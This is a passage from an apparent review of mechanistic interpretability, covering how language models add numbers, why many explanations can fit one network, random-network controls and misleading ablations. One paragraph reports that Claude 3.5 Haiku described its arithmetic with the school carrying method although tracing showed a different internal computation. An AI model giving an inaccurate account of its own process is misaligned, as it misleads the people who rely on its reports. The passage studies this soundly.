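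"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that each model it studies represents a number by its position on a line and its angle on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line and one circle make a helix, so the paper calls the whole arrangement a generalised helix. For 37 + 48, the angles on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers are 252 and 288 degrees. They add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees and stands for a last digit of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, the angles are 133.2 and 172.8 degrees, which add up to 306 degrees and stand for 85.

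To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, they adapted activation patching. They fitted a helix to the model's activity, then replaced the real activity for one of the numbers with the fitted values. The helix needs only nine values per number, while the model's full activity takes 4,096. At its best layer, the helix had 86 per cent of the effect of inserting the full activity. A curve with the same number of terms but no circles had 37 per cent of that effect. This is good evidence that the circles matter for addition. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as division, so the model probably also represents numbers in ways that the helix does not capture.

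Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J computes the sum. A few attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers build a helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. With 1 per cent of the neurons left intact and the rest held at their average activity, the model still answered 80 per cent of the prompts correctly. Replacing the activity of those intact neurons with fitted waves preserved about three-quarters of their performance.

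The researchers could not isolate how the blocks combine two helices into one, although they suspect trigonometric identities like those in the modular networks. The evidence that GPT-J stores numbers as a helix is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it adds by rotating one. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

### A bag of heuristics

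Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion a few months earlier in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which covered GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B as well as Llama3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and examined what individual neurons respond to.

The researchers first used activation patching to find the circuit for arithmetic. When they replaced all activity outside this circuit in Llama3-8B with average activity, the model kept 96 per cent of its performance by their measure. Keeping about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) per layer in the later feed-forward blocks was enough to get correct answers.

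Many of these neurons follow simple patterns. For a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", one neuron activates because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Another pattern depends only on whether the first number is even. No single neuron picks out the answer, 158, but many of them raise its score slightly. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics because the rules of thumb work in no particular order. They matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to at least one pattern, counting a match when more than 60 per cent of the prompts overlapped.

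Silencing all the neurons with one pattern lowered accuracy on prompts that fitted the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and did less damage on other prompts. Silencing neurons chosen to fit a particular prompt lowered accuracy much further than silencing the same number of other neurons. The patterns therefore help to predict which neurons the network needs for a given sum.

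These results do not show that the list of patterns is complete or correctly divided. People chose the categories by looking at the activity, which Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The 96 per cent figure also applies to the whole circuit, and it would be the same even if the heuristics described the circuit's neurons incorrectly.

In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics built up gradually during training, and the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. This pattern looks quite unlike grokking.

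On average, the heuristic neurons that fitted a problem gave a slightly weaker combined push towards the right answer on problems Llama3-8B got wrong than on those it got right. Missing heuristics were not the reason for its mistakes, because on average more heuristic neurons fitted the problems it got wrong.

### Rough size and last digit

Anthropic studied its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku with a different tool, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. Researchers train a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks that produces nearly the same output but is made of parts that are easier to interpret, called features. For a single prompt, they draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each feature influenced the others and the answer. Because the replacement is an approximation, they check important steps by strengthening or suppressing features in the original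 model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to trace how a language model adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Neither path is enough by itself, but a number in the low to mid 90s that ends in 5 must be 95.

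When asked how it had got the answer, the model gave a different account. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic separately. The mismatch is a good reason not to accept a model's explanation as evidence of its method. However, this mismatch concerns sums that the model answers at once. A model that writes out the carrying step by step may actually use that method, because it can use the earlier tokens when it computes later ones.

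Attribution graphs are not always this clear. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How far the three accounts agree

| | Helix | Bag of heuristics | Parallel paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and 70B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Mainly describes | How the model stores numbers | What single neurons respond to | How features combine on one prompt |
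| Main intervention | Inserting a fitted helix | Silencing neurons by pattern | Changing features in the traced paths |
| How much it explains | 86% of the effect of inserting real activity | Patterns for 91% of the important neurons | Satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts, arithmetic or not |

The percentages measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the accounts. The first two studies both used GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of model does not explain the differences.

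The accounts describe different levels, which resolves much of their disagreement. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the circle that repeats every two numbers. One that responds to answers between 150 and 180 needs information about size, which the line provides. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also resemble two parts of the helix, with the circle that repeats every 10 numbers giving the last digit and the line giving the rough size. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J respond in waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, as we would expect if heuristic neurons read from a helix.

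Kantamneni and Tegmark think that the neurons carry out one algorithm, but Nikankin and colleagues disagree. The step missing from the helix account would settle this. A direct test would be to turn the stored angles of one number by the amount that stands for adding 7 and see whether the answer goes up by 7. This should work about equally well for all sums if the model adds by rotation, but well for some and badly for others if it relies on a collection of partial rules.

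None of this evidence supports the idea that a language model adds by one short rule. The best example of such a rule comes from a network trained only on modular addition, where a few lines of trigonometry can replace most of what the network does. The language model GPT-J needs more than 4,500 neurons to complete 80 per cent of two-digit sums.

In both the modular networks and the language models, each clue leaves many answers open, and only the right answer fits them all. This higher-level summary is helpful, but it does not specify which clues a particular model uses or where it will make mistakes.

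A description can also be short for one prompt without being short for the whole task. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, described networks with AND and OR rules. An AND rule adds a fixed amount to the output when all of certain words are present, and an OR rule does so when any of them are. The researchers hid ten words or phrases from a prompt in every possible combination. About 100 rules then reproduced the outputs of language models with up to 14 billion parameters almost perfectly. But the researchers work out the rules separately for each prompt, so the rules describe a model's response to one text rather than a general method.

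Other models may well add differently. The models in all three studies can represent a number such as 226 as a single token, but Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma-2-9B tokenizes each digit separately, so it needs a further method to combine the digits. They also expect that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms.

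## When several rules fit the same behaviour

A network can add modulo 59 by the clock method or the pizza method, and particles can flock by aligning or by turning away from each other. In both cases, researchers cannot identify the rule from the behaviour alone. Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) extend this idea to neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards researchers have set.

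### Settings, rules and levels

One model can fit the same behaviour with different settings. Suppose a system multiplies its input by a and then by b. It gives the same output with a = 2 and b = 3 as with a = 1 and b = 6, so no amount of input and output data can distinguish these settings. Measuring the signal between the two steps would show which pair the system uses.

Different rules can also produce the same output. The logic function XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both rules give the same answer for every input but use different intermediate steps.

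Different descriptions of a system don't always compete. David Marr and Tomaso Poggio distinguished three levels for understanding a system that processes information. The computational level is the problem it solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. The same calculator can be correctly described as adding numbers, as working column by column with carrying, and as using transistors. Two explanations conflict only if they disagree about the same behaviour at the same level.

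### One rhythm from many circuits

Neuroscientists have most thoroughly studied how different settings can produce the same behaviour in a small circuit that controls part of the stomach in lobsters and crabs. Its neurons fire in three bursts, always in the same order, a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a version of the circuit with three model cells. A pacemaker rhythmically inhibits the other two, LP and PY, which fire when the inhibition ends.

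The researchers chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all with realistic behaviour. They gave each of the seven synapses five or six possible strengths, from zero to a strength that almost completely controls the receiving cell. Then they simulated every combination:

| Requirement | Circuits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| The three cells burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
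| Fifteen features of the rhythm also match real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The fifteen features included the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A rhythm matched if every feature was within two standard deviations of its average in recordings from 99 lobsters. Each of the 150 combinations of cells could produce a matching rhythm.

Prinz and colleagues also tried a stricter requirement. They picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and looked for others that differed from each by less than 10 per cent on all fifteen features. They found 534, 633 and 207 such circuits, and within these groups most synapses still varied over the whole range. One exception was the synapse from LP to PY, which was weak in 99.9 per cent of the 452,516 circuits, as it is in real animals.

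These simulations show that many settings would work, but not that animals use them. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to examine critically the idea that animals do. Real circuits must also keep working when hormones and other chemicals alter their cells, which the simulated circuits did not have to do. Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement could rule out some of their circuits.

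### What real crabs add

Real circuits do differ from crab to crab. Goaillard, Taylor and colleagues (2009), in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, recorded the rhythm in 69 wild crabs. One cycle took between 0.53 and 1.44 seconds, but each burst started and ended at nearly the same point in the cycle in every animal. The circuits' parts varied much more, and one current that makes LP more excitable differed almost sixfold between crabs.

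Some of this variation cancels out. LP receives inhibitory connections from two kinds of pacemaker cell. In 22 crabs, the standard deviations of the two connections' strengths were 33 and 40 per cent of their averages. If the strengths had varied independently, the standard deviation of their total would have been about 26 per cent of its average. It was 19 per cent, because crabs in which one connection was strong tended to have a weak one from the other kind of cell.

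Goaillard and colleagues warn that such correlations, though they look like compensation, may not be necessary for the circuit to work. Some could be side effects of how the animal develops. A parameter may also vary because its exact value does not matter.

One sensible response is to infer all the settings that fit instead of a single best one. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* does this for the pyloric circuit with 31 parameters, which shows how a change in one parameter can offset a change in another. Averaging the settings that fit is risky because the average may not fit. In the system that multiplies by a and then b, averaging the two solutions gives a = 1.5 and b = 4.5, whose product is 6.75 instead of 6.

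Another response is to disturb the circuit. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that this can expose differences between circuits that otherwise look identical. For example, injecting current can shift the timing of the rhythm by an amount that depends on the connections. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* applied this idea to 100 model circuits with different parameters and similar rhythms. The circuits were more robust to changes in their synapses than to changes in the cells' own electrical properties.

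### Every explanation of a tiny network

Unlike researchers studying crabs, those studying artificial networks can record and change every part exactly. Méloux and colleagues tested whether this access is enough to single out one explanation. They trained a small network to compute XOR. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, so a computer could check every possible circuit.

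They followed two strategies that researchers use on larger models. The first finds a circuit and then works out what its neurons compute. The other starts from a candidate algorithm and searches the network for it. Each strategy has to answer two questions, and none of the four had a unique answer:

| Question | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts form the circuit? | The circuit gives every right answer by itself | 85 circuits |
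| What do its neurons compute? | Each neuron's activity fits a logic gate | 535.8 readings per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network use? | Swapping activity changes the output as the algorithm predicts | Both of the two algorithms tested |
| Where in the network is it? | The same | 159 placements for the two algorithms |

The 85 circuits and their readings alone amount to 45,543 explanations.

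A smaller network, with weights set by hand, shows how one neuron can have several readings. Its three neurons compute 2A + B, "A and B", and a copy of B. The output is half of neuron 1, minus twice neuron 2, plus half of neuron 3:

| A | B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

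To describe neuron 1 as a logic gate, a researcher must decide which values count as "on". If 1, 2 and 3 count as on, the neuron computes "A or B". If only 2 and 3 do, it copies A. Both readings fit the output. If only 3 counts as on, the reading fails, because the first and third rows then look the same inside the network but have different outputs.

Swapping activity is a stricter test, and both remaining readings fail it here. When only A is 1, neuron 1 is 2. If the neuron stands for "A or B", changing its value to 1 should make no difference, since both values count as on. But the output falls from 1 to 0.5. The other reading fails in the same way when only B is 1 and neuron 1 is changed from 1 to 0. In the trained network, though, 159 placements passed this kind of test perfectly.

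When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The first strategy's counts are too low because its search left out the densest circuits and any gate spread over several neurons. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

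The totals are less alarming than they look, because the researchers count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Location doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which algorithm a network uses. The problem for them is that two different algorithms both passed.

It is hard to predict how common the problem is in language models. Fewer explanations fit networks trained on several logic functions at once, at least up to four functions, perhaps because these networks had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger, which should increase the number of explanations, but they also learn far more tasks, which could reduce it.

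### Whether one explanation is needed

Some researchers reply that an explanation does not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue against assuming that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists choose whether to study cells, organs or whole animals based on their purpose, without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

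This is a good answer when the explanations belong to different levels, or when rival explanations always predict the same results. For example, physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions.

A rule's usefulness in past tests is a less convincing reason to accept it when rival rules agree on all those tests but would disagree on a new one, because the past results can't be used to determine which rule will fail. A researcher who picks the wrong algorithm for a network may predict its answers correctly until it receives an unusual input or someone edits a neuron.

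Preferring the simplest explanation helps only a little, since Méloux and colleagues found that this did not single out one explanation. They also doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one. They suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to cover all the network's internal states and justify leaving any part out.

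*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops such standards in more detail. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network. Under its proposal, researchers should state in advance which questions they will use the stand-in to answer, what forms it may take and how they will measure its errors. They should also report how uncertain the result is.

The paper distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same behaviour. Sometimes there is too little evidence to choose between them, as when many models predict the same outputs equally well. Restricting the kinds of explanation allowed can then help. In other cases, the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. Researchers then need more targeted interventions, because a method that allows only one mechanism will miss the others. A list of questions written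 in advance still cannot cover situations nobody has foreseen.

### A microprocessor as a test animal

Researchers need to know whether their methods can find a correct explanation before they ask whether that explanation is unique. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that was used in early home computers and game consoles. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and treated starting up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

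The researchers removed one transistor at a time. In 1,565 cases the removal had no effect, and in 1,560 cases none of the games would start. Removing any one of the other 385 transistors stopped some games but not others. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specialised for a game, so a neuroscientist would be wrong to conclude from these results that the chip has a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

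Other methods also found patterns that were real but misleading. Some transistors' switching rates depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although these transistors had no direct role in setting it. Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, but larger groups were far from independent, as Schneidman and colleagues had found for neurons in the retina. The chip's overall activity had a roughly power-law spectrum, which some researchers take as a sign of criticality in brains.

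A method for inferring which regions of the chip influence each other got some connections right and missed others. Another method, which summarises the activity of all the transistors with a few signals, found the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, both real parts of its operation. But none of the results came close to an engineering textbook's account of how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions.

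Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor. Their test was also harsh, because starting a game uses many functions at once. They think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Neuroscientists can sometimes design such tasks, as with the locust between two virtual bands. The study is still strong evidence that complete data and standard analyses are not enough to provide an explanation.

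The microprocessor study was in effect a planted-rule test, because the chip's makers had put the algorithm there. Researchers can also plant a rule in an artificial network by setting its weights by hand, as in the three-neuron XOR example, where the rule for neuron 1 was 2A + B. The method that labels neurons as on or off allows only logic gates, so it could not find this rule, yet it still returned two consistent answers. Testing a method on a planted rule can therefore reveal that the right explanation was never among the candidates. A method's success on a hand-set network is weaker evidence about trained networks, whose weights are usually much less tidy.

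### Explanations of untrained networks

Another check is to run a method on a system where there is nothing to find. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis showed apparently active spots in its brain. Scanners measure thousands of spots, and if each has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test by chance, about 50 in a thousand will pass. The active spots disappear when the analysis corrects for the number of tests.

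A network with random weights is the AI researcher's equivalent of a dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the language model BERT with all its weights randomised. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. The random weights encoded nothing about films, but the activity carried enough information about the words for the classifier to learn from.

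Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activity from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers usually label each feature by showing a language model text that activates it and asking for a description. They then score the description by testing whether a language model can use it to recognise where the feature is active.

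The team trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. The two sets of scores were similar in many settings, especially with larger models. Scores were near chance only when the team gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, so that the model's activity no longer reflected the text.

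A good score therefore does not show that a feature came from training, since it may reflect patterns in language that remain even in a random network. Features in random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring this kind of abstractness and routinely comparing results with those from random networks.

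Testing a finding against a random network is a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. Comparing a trained network with a partly trained one, or with one in which only some layers are random, can show more precisely where the finding comes from. But none of these comparisons can distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network and fail on the random one.

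### When silencing a part misleads

Ablation seems to avoid some of these problems because it changes the system instead of only observing it. But the rest of the system reacts to the change, which can make a part look more or less important than it is.

A male zebra finch's courtship song depends on a brain area called HVC, which receives input from a smaller area called Nif. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected the Nif of five birds with a drug that temporarily silences neurons. The birds were singing within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. When the researchers permanently destroyed Nif in five other birds, those birds sang almost normally as soon as they started singing again, two days later. The first result alone would naturally suggest that Nif helps to produce the song.

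To find out what happened in between, the team destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. The procedure worked in four birds. The sudden loss of input from Nif made HVC's activity drop sharply, but HVC adjusted and its activity recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but the song was back to normal by the second day. The pattern of HVC activity during singing was back to normal by the third.

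Experiments on rats had a similar result. The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing their motor cortex disrupted this skill, but rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed could still perform it when tested days later. Neither the rats nor the birds had practised in the meantime, so they had not relearned their skills.

Otchy and colleagues make a strong case that sudden silencing can exaggerate an area's role. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* explains that recovery after permanent damage is also ambiguous, since the area may never have been directly involved or another area may have taken over its job. In the songbirds, recordings from HVC favour the first explanation.

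Like the crabs, the birds in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* could produce nearly the same behaviour with a circuit in a different state. Researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs were disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the originals, although some of the activity in HVC was still abnormal.

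Language models can also compensate, but much faster. When researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the network may partly make up for it during the same run, without any change to the weights. This is called self-repair. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the score of the right answer. If a later head adds 2 points more than usual when the first is removed, the ablation lowers the score by only 1. Someone who looks only at the final score would underestimate the head's normal contribution by two-thirds. The induction heads that Singh and colleagues studied compensated for each other in a similar way.

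The two kinds of error require different precautions. In an animal, researchers can compare sudden and lasting silencing and record from downstream areas. In a language model, they can measure a head's direct effect on the output, or remove the head while holding later parts at their normal activity.

### From present information to organisation

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the history of neuroscience to set out what different kinds of evidence can support. Their principles form a ladder of increasingly ambitious claims:

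| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Someone can read it from the activity | Transistors tuned to pixel brightness |
| The system uses it | Changing it alters later activity or behaviour | Replacing GPT-J's activity for a number with a fitted helix |
| This part has this role | Specific predictions about what should change, and where | Letting one head do the previous-token head's job, which gives one-layer models in-context learning |
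| The parts are organised this way | Several interventions that separate possible arrangements | Silencing one or both sides of a mouse's motor cortex |
| The organisation is general | The same result in other animals, networks or conditions | Burst timing in 69 crabs |

At every step, researchers should also ask how far a finding depends on how they measured it, and treat their choice of parts, such as neurons or whole populations, as a hypothesis. Hu and colleagues describe the process as a cycle, because a result high on the ladder may show that the original choice of parts was wrong.

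The mouse experiment shows how to reach the fourth step. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex fire in a pattern that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the wait ended. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. If the researchers had silenced only one side, they could have concluded that the area did not matter.

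The ladder helps prevent the common mistake of treating evidence for one claim as evidence for the next. The couplings in a maximum entropy model belong on the first step because they show that one neuron's activity carries information about another's, but not that either neuron uses it. A simple ablation supports a claim on the second step at most, and the songbird example shows that it can mislead even there. Reproducing a pattern in a simulation, which Epstein treats as a minimum test, does not fit neatly on any step because it involves no evidence from the real parts.

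Even when a claim is high on the ladder, other claims may fit the evidence equally well. The 159 placements in the XOR network all passed a causal test of what particular neurons stand for, which is evidence for the third step. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to design interventions that separate competing explanations, but researchers can do this only for explanations someone has thought of.

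The ladder also doesn't specify how many interventions are enough. With 100 parts, there are 100 ways to silence one, 4,950 ways to silence two and 161,700 ways to silence three. If three parts can each do the same job, only silencing all three will stop the behaviour. Researchers can't test every combination in a brain or a large language model, so they need a theory of the system to choose which ones to try.

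The final step partly solves this problem, because rival explanations may have something in common. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the features found by sparse autoencoders change from one training run to the next, while the broader patterns of activity they cover are reproducible. Similarly, nobody could infer all seven synapses in the simulated lobster circuits from the rhythm, but almost every circuit that produced it had a weak connection from LP to PY.
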